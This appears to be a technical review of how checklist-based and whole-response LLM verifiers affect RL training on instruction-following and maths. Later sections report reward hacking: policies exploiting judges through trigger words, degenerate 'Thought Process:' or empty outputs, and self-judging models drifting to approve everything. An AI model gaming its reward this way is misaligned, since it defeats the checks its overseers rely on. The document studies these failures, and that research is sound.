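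A² + 1/(4K) ≤ 1 − q

The checklist can still have the smaller error on a response that doesn't meet this condition, because the actual variance is usually below the limit. But if A² alone exceeds 1 − q, the checklist has the larger error no matter how many items it contains, because adding items reduces only the variance.

In this inequality, the checklist's error on an incomplete response grows with the share of satisfied items, while the overall verdict's error stays the same. The checklist's error is therefore largest on incomplete responses that satisfy almost every item.

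### Measured error rates

Dash and colleagues estimated the four rates on responses that Command R7B wrote before training. Both GPT-OSS models judged each response once as a whole and once constraint by constraint, and the rule checker supplied the true labels.

| Rate | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall sensitivity (p) | 0.477 | 0.552 |
| Item sensitivity (p′) | 0.873 | 0.860 |
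| Overall specificity (q) | 0.662 | 0.709 |
| Item specificity (q′) | 0.717 | 0.712 |
| Overall informativeness (α) | 0.139 | 0.261 |
| Item informativeness (α′) | 0.590 | 0.572 |

GPT-OSS-20B's overall verdict is a weak signal by these labels, approving 47.7% of complete responses and 33.8% of incomplete ones. Its item verdicts are much more informative, almost entirely because of their higher sensitivity. Both verifiers reject failed items about as often as they reject failed responses.

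The condition for complete responses, p′ ≥ p, holds for both verifiers by a wide margin. For incomplete responses, the checklist has the larger squared error at any length when the share of satisfied items is above a limit that depends on the verifier's rates. With GPT-OSS-20B, 1 − q is 0.338 and its square root is 0.581, which the average reward A reaches when the response satisfies (0.581 − 0.283)/0.590, or about 51%, of its items. With GPT-OSS-120B, the limit is about 44%.

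Every near miss on a list of three or more items satisfies at least two thirds of the list, which is above both limits. On a two-item list, a near miss satisfies half, which is just under the limit for GPT-OSS-20B. The checklist still has a larger error than the overall verdict in that case, 0.41 compared with 0.34, because of the variance of only two verdicts.

### A list of three items

The theorem gives no single answer for a policy that writes both complete and incomplete responses. The table applies the theorem's formulas, with the exact variance instead of its upper limit, to a three-item list and the measured rates. Dash and colleagues do not report this calculation. A positive number in the last two columns means the checklist has the smaller squared error.

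| Items satisfied | Overall error, 20B | Checklist error, 20B | Reduction with checklist, 20B | Reduction with checklist, 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.523 | 0.053 | +0.470 | +0.388 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.338 | 0.505 | −0.167 | −0.207 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.338 | 0.287 | +0.051 | +0.003 |
| 0 of 3 | 0.338 | 0.148 | +0.190 | +0.140 |

The checklist has lower squared error than the overall verdict on complete responses and poor ones, but higher error on near misses. If a policy writes only complete responses and near misses, the two methods have the same average squared error with GPT-OSS-20B when about 26% of the responses are complete. In a group of three complete responses and five near misses, the checklist lowers the average by 0.07. In a group of one complete response and seven near misses, it raises the average by 0.09. With GPT-OSS-120B, the averages are equal when about 35% of the responses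 are complete.

Command R7B scored 73.89 on IFEval before training. If that is the share of prompts with a complete response, the checklist has the smaller average error even if all the remaining responses are near misses. The advantage disappears on hard prompts, where complete responses are rare and a reward that distinguishes them matters most for training.

Most of the gain on complete responses comes from the higher sensitivity of item verdicts rather than from averaging. The overall verdict has an error of 0.523, while a single item verdict has an error of 1 − 0.873 = 0.127. Averaging three item verdicts lowers the error to 0.053. Of the total reduction of 0.470, higher sensitivity accounts for 0.396 and averaging for 0.074.

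The estimate of overall sensitivity is therefore crucial, and there is reason to think it is too low. A verifier that judges the whole response may also consider its content, which the rule checker ignores. Dash and colleagues describe a prompt that asks for two science fiction books and a fixed closing line. A response that lists *1984* and *Brave New World* could pass every rule, but the verifier may reject it because critics often classify these books as political fiction. The comparison counts this as a false rejection, even though the verifier was applying a requirement that the labels don't cover.

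Dash and colleagues do not estimate how many of the rejections are of this kind. If GPT-OSS-20B's overall sensitivity were really 0.80, the gain on complete responses in the three-item case would fall from 0.47 to 0.15, and the balance point would rise from 26% to 53%. The condition p′ ≥ p would still hold, but the policy would have to be considerably better before the checklist beat the single overall verdict.

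### What the result depends on

The checklist loses to the overall verdict on near misses because the target is strict success. If the ideal reward for satisfying two of three items were 2/3 instead of 0, the checklist would be much more accurate than the overall verdict on these responses. GPT-OSS-20B's checklist reward for them averages 0.676, and its squared error against the 2/3 target would be about 0.05. The overall verdict can only be 0 or 1, and its squared error would be 0.33.

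Independence matters less than the theorem suggests. It affects only the variance, and on near misses most of the checklist's error is bias (0.457 of the 0.505). On complete responses, the proof requires only that averaging never increase the variance. Even if GPT-OSS-20B's mistakes always occurred on all three items together, its checklist error would be 0.127, still far below 0.523.

Still, the errors on different items are probably not independent. A judge's general impression of a text can affect its separate scores, which researchers call a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, measured an average residual halo correlation of 0.26 for language-model judges, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49, and cautions that such figures depend heavily on the calibration. Correlated errors mainly weaken the case for longer checklists.

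The assumption of equal error rates across items is harder to defend. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between a judge's average score on responses that satisfy an item and on those that fail it. For yes/no verdicts, this difference is the item's informativeness α′. With Mistral-7B as the judge, it averaged 0.71 with a variance of 0.14 (a standard deviation of 0.37). Some of that spread may be sampling noise, because their definition takes the averages within one group of candidate responses.

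Unequal rates change the reward for a near miss. On a three-item list, failing an item lowers the expected reward by a third of that item's α′, which is 0.30 if α′ is 0.9 but only 0.07 if it is 0.2. Two responses that each fail one item can therefore receive quite different rewards, and training gives the policy only a weak push to satisfy an item that the verifier can barely judge. Fan and colleagues found the effect in rankings of pairs where one response truly satisfied more items than the other. Mistral-7B's raw scores ordered these pairs correctly 99.0% of the time when the uneven differences favoured the better response, and 86.4% when they favoured the worse one.

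The theorem also assumes that the overall verdict has the same false-approval rate for all incomplete responses. A real verifier is likely to approve a near miss more often than a response that fails everything. If so, the comparison above favors the overall verdict too much on near misses and the checklist too much on very poor responses. In the three-item case, the checklist would have the smaller squared error on near misses only if GPT-OSS-20B's overall verdict approved more than half of them. Dash and colleagues do not break down false approvals by the number of failed constraints, so their data can't show how often the verifier approves near misses.

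### The 81.5% figure

Dash and colleagues report that 81.5% of the sampled responses meet a condition on bias alone, with either verifier. For a complete response, the condition is again p′ ≥ p. For an incomplete response, the checklist's bias must not exceed the overall verdict's, which requires:

α′Δ* ≤ q′ − q

The measured rates leave almost no room for partial credit. Dividing q′ − q by α′ gives the largest permitted relaxation gap, 0.093 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.005 for GPT-OSS-120B. An incomplete response that satisfies even one of K items has a gap of at least 1/K, so to stay within the limit, the list would need at least 11 items for GPT-OSS-20B and about 190 for GPT-OSS-120B.

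IFEval's lists are much shorter. Zhou and colleagues started each prompt with one to three randomly chosen constraints. Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues (2025) count 305 prompts with one constraint, 179 with two and 57 with three in the English original, which they extend to other languages in *M-IFEval*. The smallest gap above zero is therefore 1/3. Dash and colleagues do not specify which prompts the graded responses came from, but the conclusion also holds for the training prompts. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that these have at most ten constraints, so their smallest gap above zero is 0.1.

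The condition thus holds only when the gap is exactly zero, meaning the response satisfies either every constraint or none. This is true of 81.5% of responses, and the other 18.5% satisfy only some constraints. The two verifiers therefore have identical figures even though their limits differ by a factor of about 18. The 81.5% depends on Command R7B's responses and on how many constraints each prompt has. It would be the same for any verifier that was slightly more specific on items than on whole responses and at least as sensitive.

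More than half of IFEval's prompts (56%) have only one constraint. They involve neither partial credit nor averaging, so they cannot test the trade-off.

The bias condition ignores variance, which is large for a single verdict, so 81.5% is also not the share of responses on which the checklist has the smaller total error. With GPT-OSS-20B, a response that satisfies one of three constraints fails the condition, but its total error is still smaller with the checklist (0.287 against 0.338). This is the only such exception on IFEval's short lists. When a response satisfies one of two constraints or two of three, the overall verdict has the smaller error.

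The estimates also treat the true constraints as the items, whereas training used lists written by DeepSeek-R1, which mostly have five to eight items. Responses are more likely to satisfy only part of a longer list. In the earlier example of a policy that satisfies each of eight items with probability 0.9, only about 43% of responses would satisfy all eight and so meet the bias condition. The generated items also have no true labels, so the verifiers' sensitivity and specificity on them are unknown.

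### Squared error as a yardstick

Even a correct application of the theorem may not predict which reward trains the better policy. The theorem uses the same baseline b in all three updates, so a constant added to every reward counts as an error. But such a constant cancels in GRPO. In other policy-gradient methods, it leaves the expected update unchanged, because the probabilities of all responses sum to 1 and the vector s therefore averages to zero under the policy.

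A verifier that added 0.3 to the correct reward for every response would have a squared error of 0.09 on each one without harming GRPO training.

In the three-item case with GPT-OSS-20B, the overall verdict has the smaller squared error on near misses, mainly because it gives them a low average reward of 0.338. But it gives complete responses only 0.477, a difference of 0.139. The checklist gives near misses 0.676 and complete responses 0.873, a difference of 0.197, so it distinguishes the two better despite its larger error on near misses.

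The checklist's rewards are also less noisy. Separation here means the difference in mean reward divided by the standard deviation of that difference. Adding the same constant to every reward or rescaling them all does not change it.

| Complete response against a near miss, three items | Overall verdict | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in mean reward, 20B | 0.139 | 0.197 |
| Separation, 20B | 0.20 | 0.68 |
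| Difference in mean reward, 120B | 0.261 | 0.191 |
| Separation, 120B | 0.39 | 0.64 |

By this measure, the checklist is better with both verifiers on the comparison where it does worse by squared error. These figures depend on the same assumptions as the theorem, including independence. The difference in mean reward shrinks as the list grows.

Other analyses of noisy rewards also use the difference rather than the distance from the true reward. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) measure the strength of the training signal by the informativeness α and note that GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds another factor.

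*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives that factor for yes/no rewards in GRPO. The average advantage of a correct response exceeds that of an incorrect one by α/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If half of the responses are complete, this difference is 0.28 for GPT-OSS-20B's overall verdict and 0.53 for GPT-OSS-120B's, compared with 2 for a perfect verifier. In the paper's simplified model, the policy improves whenever α is positive, and errors only slow the improvement. In experiments on Python programming with artificial errors in the rewards, the policy went from improving to declining as α fell below zero, as predicted.

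A policy can sometimes learn well from verdicts that are nearly as uninformative as GPT-OSS-20B's overall ones, which affects how much weight the variance deserves. Gupta and Joshi inverted the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions, which corresponds to an α of 0.2, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% on clean rewards. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were inverted.

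If error rates are equal across responses, the overall verdict's expected reward is (1 − q) + αS, which is strict success S with an offset and a scale. Neither changes how GRPO ranks responses on average, so the error counted as bias in the theorem has no effect on that ranking. The rest of the error is noise, which more samples can reduce. The checklist's reward is less noisy, but its partial credit does not cancel, and more samples cannot remove it.

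*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues informally that judging items separately gives a cleaner signal. When one overall comparison covers K equally weighted items, the information it carries about any single item falls roughly in proportion to 1/K². However, this argument supports rewarding one item at a time rather than averaging the item verdicts, which mixes the items again before the update.

In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) replace squared error with a ratio similar to separation. They assume that each response has a hidden quality, that every item becomes easier to pass as quality rises, and that verdicts are independent given the quality. Their ratio is the squared rate at which the average reward rises with quality, divided by the variance of the reward. The best weight for an item depends on how sharply its verdicts distinguish responses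 near the current quality level. If two items differ in difficulty or sharpness, no fixed set of weights is best at every level, so a plain average that suits a weak policy may suit a stronger one less well. Because quality is measured on a continuous scale, the analysis does not single out complete responses, and a reward can score well on the ratio while still giving near misses most of the credit.

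## Item-by-item and whole-response judging compared in experiments

For a near miss, the overall verdict does better on squared error, while the checklist does better on separation. Dash and colleagues tested which works better in practice by training a policy on each reward, with both GPT-OSS verifiers.

### Training on checklists and on overall verdicts

The table shows the IFEval score of each trained policy next to the separation between a complete response and a near miss. The separations follow from the error rates in the previous section and assume a list of six items, since most training lists had five to eight. Dash and colleagues report the scores but not the separations.

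| Verifier | IFEval, checklist | IFEval, overall verdict | Separation, checklist | Separation, overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.20 | 80.80 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.00 | 85.58 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

The checklist policy finished 3.4 points ahead of the overall-verdict policy with the smaller verifier, but 0.58 points behind with the larger one. Switching to the larger verifier raised the overall-verdict policy's score by 4.78 points and the checklist policy's by only 0.80. Judging by the error rates, only the overall verdict is more informative with the larger verifier. A checklist therefore seems to help most when the overall verdict is noisy.

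However, results from two verifiers are weak evidence of a trend, and the differences are small. If the score counts whole prompts, 3.4 points is about 18 of IFEval's 541 prompts, and 0.58 points is about three. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of a little over two points, or less if the two policies tend to fail the same prompts. Training runs also vary by chance, and Dash and colleagues mention no repeated runs or error bars. The GPT-OSS-20B result is suggestive, and the GPT-OSS-120B result is best read as a tie.

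For comparison, they fine-tuned the same starting model on answers written by GPT-OSS-120B. That policy scored 81.93 on IFEval, between the scores of the two policies trained with GPT-OSS-20B. With a verifier this noisy, reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning on the larger model's answers only when it used the checklist.

Training on GPT-OSS-120B's overall verdicts produced the best of these policies, even though they approve only 55% of the responses that the rule checker labels complete. Some of the apparent false rejections may be correct, as with *1984* and its genre, and Dash and colleagues argue that such verdicts can still be useful in training. If many of these rejections are correct, the table understates how well the overall verdicts separate complete responses from incomplete ones.

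The comparison also depends on the quality of the generated lists. A missing or mistaken item affects only the checklist policy, because the overall verdict uses no list. Item-by-item judging could therefore still be better when the items are good, despite the near tie with GPT-OSS-120B.

On mathematics, the checklist policies did better with both verifiers. With GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, the checklist policy scored 90.20 on MATH500 and the overall-verdict policy scored 88.00, a difference of 11 problems out of 500. The score before training was 87.60. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the two policies scored 40.00 and 39.17, a difference of a quarter of one problem out of 30.

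Dash and colleagues suggest that partial credit may make the policy's rewards more informative, especially where partial progress matters. But the training prompts contained no mathematics, so no policy received partial credit for a half-finished solution. Any benefit must have come indirectly, from what the policy learned by following instructions.

### Splitting a judgment or repeating it

Scoring a response on a six-item checklist takes six verifier calls, while an overall verdict takes one. Dash and colleagues ran the verifier once per question, so the checklist policies received several times as many verdicts. A trainer could instead average six overall verdicts, which would reduce the noise without giving partial credit.

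If the six verdicts had independent errors, the separation for GPT-OSS-20B would rise from 0.20 to 0.49, the same as for the six-item checklist. For GPT-OSS-120B it would rise from 0.39 to 0.95, about twice the checklist's value. But errors in real verdicts on the same response are unlikely to be independent. For example, a verifier that classifies *1984* as political fiction will probably reject the response every time.

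Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, measured how much repetition helps on Terminal-Bench, where AI agents carry out tasks on a command line. Gemini 2.5 Flash read the records of two attempts at the same task and scored each from 1 to 20. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the successful attempt got the higher score. This measure suits GRPO because it doesn't change when a constant is added to both scores.

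Averaging 16 evaluations raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. If the errors had been independent, a majority vote of just 15 judgments, each right 74.7% of the time, would be right about 98% of the time. Most of the errors therefore persist when the model judges the same pair again. Kwok and colleagues attribute the diminishing gains to correlated biases on harder examples.

Asking different questions might avoid some of these shared errors. Kwok and colleagues replaced the question of whether an attempt is correct with three criteria: whether it meets all the task's requirements, whether its output has the expected format, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure. Each criterion alone was between 75.2% and 76.4% accurate, and the average of all three was 78.3% accurate.

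The gain of two to three points is about as large as the gain from repetition. It is hard to attribute to splitting, because the experiment compares three criteria with one criterion, not with one question asked three times. The three criteria also differ from checklist items because they are the same for every task, and the one about requirements is close to an overall verdict. The result is more direct evidence for combining several views of a whole attempt than for dividing a task into parts.

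The same experiments show that a single overall score can break ties between responses, so tie-breaking through partial credit is a weaker practical argument for checklists. When Gemini 2.5 Flash gave each attempt one whole-number score, the two attempts tied in 26.7% of comparisons. Kwok and colleagues found no ties when they instead averaged all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each.

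Such scores also gave a modest gain in training. Qwen3-8B normally received a reward for the correct answer and format on mathematics problems. When a graded score for the quality of its reasoning was added, it reached the same accuracy with about 10% fewer training steps, averaged over three runs. The graded score did not require a checklist for each problem.

### Splitting the requirements or the response

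A judge can also split the response itself into separate claims and check each one, but this can miss omissions that a checklist should catch. Checklist items come from the prompt, so a requirement that the response ignores still has an item and should get a "no". The response's own claims cover only what it says, so they can all be true even if half the answer is missing.

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared the two kinds of splitting with whole-response judging. The judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labeled the candidate as supported, partially supported or unsupported. A correct but incomplete candidate counted as partially supported. In every variant, the judge gave one final label in a single call, so the results involve no averaging or partial credit.

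One of the question sets was ASQA, whose ambiguous questions need an answer that covers several readings. Zhang used 200 of these questions with two candidates each. One was an exact copy of the reference, and the other gave only the first half of the answers. The table shows the percentage of correct labels.

| Judge | Splitting the response | Judging it whole | Splitting the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
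| Opus 4.6 | 77.75 | 85.00 | 97.50 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 71.50 | 81.00 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.50 | 72.00 | 93.25 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.00 | 69.75 | 86.75 |

Every judge was 7.25 to 15.5 points less accurate when it split the response than when it judged the response whole. Splitting the reference made the three tested judges 12.5 to 21.25 points more accurate but used 28–29% more tokens. The differences come mostly from incomplete answers. GPT-4.1 correctly labelled 16% of them as partial when it split the response, 46.5% when it judged the response whole and 87% when it split the reference.

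The prompt for splitting the response did not mention completeness, which could have put that method at a disadvantage. Zhang therefore tested 50 of the candidates with a version that explicitly asked for completeness. Opus 4.6 still scored 78%, compared with 88% to 94% for three versions of the whole-response prompt.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, splitting the response was instead 0.5 to 3.25 points more accurate than judging it whole, although the difference was statistically significant for only two of the four judges. The wrong responses in this set state something false, so the error is visible in their claims.

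The third set, QAMPARI, has questions with long lists of correct answers. Whole-response judging already labelled more than 99% of its candidates correctly, so splitting the reference could improve accuracy very little. This result and the ASQA results fit the pattern in the training runs, where a checklist helped when the overall verdict was less reliable but made little difference when it was more reliable.

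Like the split reference, a checklist states what a full answer should contain, so the ASQA result suggests that listing the requirements can improve a judgment even without averaging separate verdicts. This agrees with the GPT-OSS error rates, where higher item sensitivity mattered more than averaging.

### When an omission counts as a failure

However, the test favours this method. The partial candidates were built to lack half of the reference's answers, and a judge that splits the reference looks for missing answers. The fully supported candidates are exact copies, which every method accepted at least 94% of the time. The experiment therefore mainly measures how well each method detects omissions, and gives little evidence about whether it would reject good answers worded differently.

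Zhang also had Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 write answers to 50 ASQA questions. Judges that split the reference rated only 16% to 38% of these answers fully supported. Some rejections were probably right, because nobody had checked that the answers covered the whole reference. But a policy trained with such a verifier could lose reward for leaving out details that the user never needed.

How much this matters depends on the target. One question asks about the Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, and the candidate gives its ratification date, December 6, 1865. The reference also covers the amendment's passage, so the constructed label is "partially supported". Zhang labelled 60 candidates by hand and marked this one as supported because it was correct, along with eight others that had the same kind of omission.

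Those nine changes reversed the ranking. Splitting the response agreed with the hand labels on 54 or 55 of the 60 candidates, judging it whole on 52 or 53, and splitting the reference on 50 to 52. The margins are tiny and the labels come from one person, so these results do not establish that splitting the response is better. They show that the same judge can look accurate or too strict depending on whether an omission counts as a failure. A checklist has the same problem if its items require details that the prompt never asked for.

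### One score for the whole list

In Zhang's experiment, the judge listed the requirements but still gave a single label. Gunjal and colleagues tested a similar combination in training, comparing two ways of using the same checklists. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

In the separate version, the reward was the weighted share of satisfied items. Essential items had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and items about avoiding mistakes 0.9. In the joint version, the judge read the whole list with its importance labels and gave the response one score from 1 to 10. The joint version had the strongest results overall. Gunjal and colleagues say fixed weighted sums are easier to interpret and control but may be brittle.

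In the joint version, the judge considers the items together, decides how much each one matters, and scores on a ten-point scale instead of giving yes/no verdicts. Any of these changes could explain the advantage. GPT-4o-mini also scored the trained policies on HealthBench, the medical benchmark, so part of the improvement there could reflect what this judge tends to reward. GPQA-Diamond, the science benchmark, has multiple-choice answers, so it is much less exposed to this problem.

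A further experiment isolates the effect of showing the judge a list. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others, with a single score from 1 to 10 as the reward in each of these runs:

| What the judge saw besides the prompt and response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A checklist written without the reference answer | 32.0 |
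| A checklist written with the reference answer | 35.9 |

The list raised the score by 8.1 points even when its writer had no reference answer. A stronger model's knowledge isn't needed to explain this gain, because checklists that GPT-4o-mini wrote for itself led to a similar score of 32.7. Much of a checklist's benefit may therefore come from making the requirements explicit, which doesn't require separate verdicts or partial credit for each item. In the comparison by Dash and colleagues, the verifier that gave the overall verdict had no list, so the 3.4-point difference combines the effects of having a list and of judging its items one by one.

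Gunjal and colleagues tested how well judges of different sizes could tell practitioner-approved medical answers from altered versions. A checklist made every judge more accurate, and the smaller judges improved most. Qwen-7B-Instruct was the weakest judge in training without a checklist, but training with a checklist produced a policy nearly as good as those trained with larger judges.

Whether to add up separate verdicts depends on whether the items can be judged independently. Most constraints in IFEval can be, since a verifier can count bullet points without knowing whether a forbidden word appears. Medical items often have to be judged together. In one training question from Gunjal and colleagues, a patient with severe acidosis needs sodium bicarbonate. The standard formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq in the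 first four hours because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous.

The checklist has seven items with a total weight of 5.3. Suppose one response applies the formula correctly, cites the patient's data and recommends the full 780 mEq. It satisfies an essential item and an important one, so it scores 1.7/5.3, or 0.32. Another response just recommends 150 mEq over four hours, without explanation. It satisfies one essential item and scores 1.0/5.3, or 0.19.

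So the weighted sum ranks the dangerous advice above the safe advice even when the verdicts are accurate. A correct calculation has little value if the response recommends the wrong dose, but the sum still credits it. A judge that reads all seven items together can take this into account, but it may not. The results for medical policies in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* are consistent with this, since one score for the whole unchanged list preserved more appropriateness than the weighted sum did.

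## Verifiers that approve too much

The calculations so far treat a verifier's error rates as fixed. But the rates depend on which responses the policy writes, so training changes them even when the verifier stays the same.

Suppose that 20% of the untrained policy's responses satisfy a checklist item, and the verifier approves all of them. The other 80% fail the item, and the verifier rejects 70% and wrongly approves 10%. Its specificity is 70/80, or 0.88. Training makes approved responses more common, whether or not the approval was correct. If the rejected responses shrink to 7% and the correctly and wrongly approved ones keep their ratio of two to one, 62% of responses satisfy the item and 31% are wrongly approved. The specificity is now 7/38, or 0.18, although the verifier would still give each individual response the same verdict.

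Dash and colleagues measured specificities of 0.717 and 0.712 for the two GPT-OSS models on responses written before training. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi note that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs. They cite one study in which a verifier's specificity fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model writing the answers got stronger. That study did not involve reinforcement learning, and Gupta and Joshi consider a similar decline during training likely but unproven for most verifiers. They recommend measuring both kinds of error on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training.

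### A near miss when specificity falls

A near miss earns credit for the items it satisfies and sometimes for the one it fails, when the verifier wrongly approves it. On a list of eight items, the satisfied items contribute 7p′/8 on average and the failed item contributes (1 − q′)/8. Their sum is the earlier inflation formula, rearranged. The table sets p′ to GPT-OSS-20B's item sensitivity of 0.873 and varies the specificity, q′.

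| Specificity (q′) | From the seven satisfied items | From the failed item | Near miss | Complete response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.764 | 0.000 | 0.764 | 0.873 | 0.109 |
| 0.717 | 0.764 | 0.035 | 0.799 | 0.873 | 0.074 |
| 0.50 | 0.764 | 0.063 | 0.826 | 0.873 | 0.047 |
| 0.17 | 0.764 | 0.104 | 0.868 | 0.873 | 0.005 |

Most of the near miss's reward comes from partial credit, and false approvals shrink the already small gap between its reward and the complete response's. At a specificity of 0.17, the complete response earns only 0.005 more than the near miss, while chance errors on the other items are as large as before. If the errors are independent, detecting this gap takes about 180 times as many comparisons as at a specificity of 0.717.

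An average specificity can also hide large differences between items. If a verifier has a specificity of 0.82 on seven items and always approves the eighth, its average specificity is 0.72, but the policy has no incentive to satisfy the eighth item.

### Errors that a policy can exploit

Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that the structure of an error affects training more than its rate. If errors are random, the policy cannot learn to cause them. Rad and colleagues, who analysed this case, warn that more computing power won't help if the informativeness α is at or below zero, the threshold described earlier. A KL penalty can prevent extreme collapse, but it can't turn misleading verdicts into a useful signal.

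Even when errors are random, false approvals tend to hurt training more than false rejections do. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiments with α at 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false approvals, compared with 20.8 without errors. The item verdicts of both GPT-OSS models have an informativeness of nearly 0.6, so by this theory they should train a policy well, though somewhat slowly.

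The theory does not cover errors that depend on a feature of the response, because a policy can learn to produce that feature. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this by adding artificial false approvals to the reward for arithmetic problems. When every wrong answer containing the word "python" earned the full reward, the share of correct answers ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct reward. When wrong answers that opened with "Certainly" earned it instead, the share levelled off at 64.3%.

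The "python" trigger did much less harm when it worked only some of the time. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the trigger and learned almost as fast as with a correct reward. At that rate, a wrong answer with the trigger earns 0.5 on average, so its advantage becomes negative once the group's mean reward exceeds 0.5.

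Language-model judges can also approve outputs that don't answer the question. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", because the judge tended to approve responses that opened as if they were about to reason. With another judge, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly to empty outputs. Fine-tuning that judge on text it had wrongly approved prevented these collapses, but a new search still found text that the fine-tuned judges wrongly approved 9% to 31% of the time.

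### When false approvals do little harm

Some false approvals raise the reward without doing much damage. MBPP is a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and some wrong programs pass them all. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 of these tasks. One version used the original tests as the reward, and the other used about a hundred additional tests per task instead. Each version ran five times for 400 steps, and Zhang set the criterion for the main comparison before the runs.

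The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but on new tasks the policies trained on the additional tests passed only 0.20 points more often, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 points. The reward difference overstates how many programs were wrong. Zhang examined every program that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones, and judged 47.57% of them to be wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faulty tests or time limits.

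Wrongly rewarded programs did not become a larger share of all rewarded programs during training. The untrained model already made the same mistakes on most of the tasks Zhang examined, and training seems to have preserved these mistakes without teaching new ones. When a correct program and a wrongly approved one appear in the same group, they earn the same reward, so GRPO favours neither. On the task where the most such errors persisted, all 55 genuinely wrong programs were different, so the model is unlikely to have learned a single trick.

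A measurement that takes little compute, made before training, also predicted which tasks would have more false approvals. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model, took those that passed the original tests, and calculated what share of them failed the additional tests. Tasks ranked by this share closely matched their ranking by false approvals during training (a correlation of 0.80). Two other models of about the same size showed the same pattern. Zhang does not extend these findings to larger models or much longer training, where a policy might find errors that these small models did not.

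Code tests may also be a favourable case, because a program that exploits a missing test on one task is usually useless on another. A language model verifier that accepts vague wording may accept it on thousands of prompts.

### Changing only the verifier

Dash and colleagues tested how much the verifier matters for checklist training by keeping DeepSeek-R1's checklists and the rest of the set-up fixed. To save computation, they compared the policies at step 200 instead of step 500.

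| Verifier | IFEval at step 200 |
|---|---|
| No training | 73.89 |
| Untrained policy | 73.83 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 82.41 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.00 |
| Exact rule checker (no generated checklist) | 87.20 |

Training achieved nothing when the untrained policy was the verifier, even though it used the same checklists as the GPT-OSS models, so a good checklist is not enough. Dash and colleagues do not report this verifier's sensitivity or specificity, so the failure could come from false approvals, false rejections or both. They rank verifiers by the verifiers' IFEval scores, which measure how well a model follows instructions and only indirectly how well it judges whether instructions were followed.

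The difference between the two GPT-OSS verifiers is 1.59 points, or about nine prompts if the score counts whole prompts. Their measured item error rates are nearly identical and don't explain the difference. Both verifiers approve about 28% of failed constraints, yet both policies kept improving between steps 200 and 500. So a policy can make real progress on IFEval even with many false approvals. Most IFEval requirements concern form, and the policy may have found no easy way to exploit the errors.

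### When the policy judges itself

In the comparison above, the untrained policy served as a fixed verifier. Dash and colleagues also let the policy judge its own responses while it trained, so the same parameters produced both the responses and the verdicts. This avoids running a second model and can work when no stronger judge is available. However, every update also changes the verifier. The reward can rise because the responses get better or because the verdicts get more lenient, and the training objective does not distinguish between the two.

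Without safeguards, the policy's IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 by step 400. Dash and colleagues attribute the fall to *always-yes collapse*. The verifier drifts towards approving almost every item, so the reward rises while the responses get worse. With a fixed copy of the same model as the verifier, the score was 73.83 after 200 steps, so the drift is a more likely cause than poor initial judgment, although the two runs differ in length. Once every response earns the full reward, GRPO gets no signal that could reverse the drift.

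To reduce noise, Dash and colleagues have the model judge each item several times and pass it only if at least 75% of the votes are yes. They also train the model as a verifier on labelled examples, each with a prompt, a response, an item and the correct verdict, and reward it when its verdict matches the correct one.

Dash and colleagues also take training examples from the policy's current responses, a method they call replay. An item enters the training data as satisfied if at least 75% of the model's votes on it are yes, and as failed if at most 37.5% are. They leave out anything in between. This trains the verifier on the kinds of responses it currently has to judge. But the labels come from the model's own votes, so a mistake it makes consistently becomes a training example.

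The last remedy is a penalty on approvals. When a response does not pass the whole checklist, the penalty makes further yes votes less likely on items that received at least one. If the response nearly passed, these include items it does satisfy, so a strong penalty also discourages correct approvals. If the verifier wrongly passes every item, the response counts as complete and the penalty does not apply. The penalty can therefore slow a verifier's drift towards approving everything, but it has no effect once the verifier approves everything.

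Each version in the table trained for 100 steps.

| Version of self-verification | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.89 |
| Labelled examples, 3 votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.77 |
| Labelled examples, 3 votes, penalty weight 0.1 | 75.56 |
| Labelled and replayed examples, 3 votes | 76.27 |
| Labelled and replayed examples, 8 votes | 77.02 |

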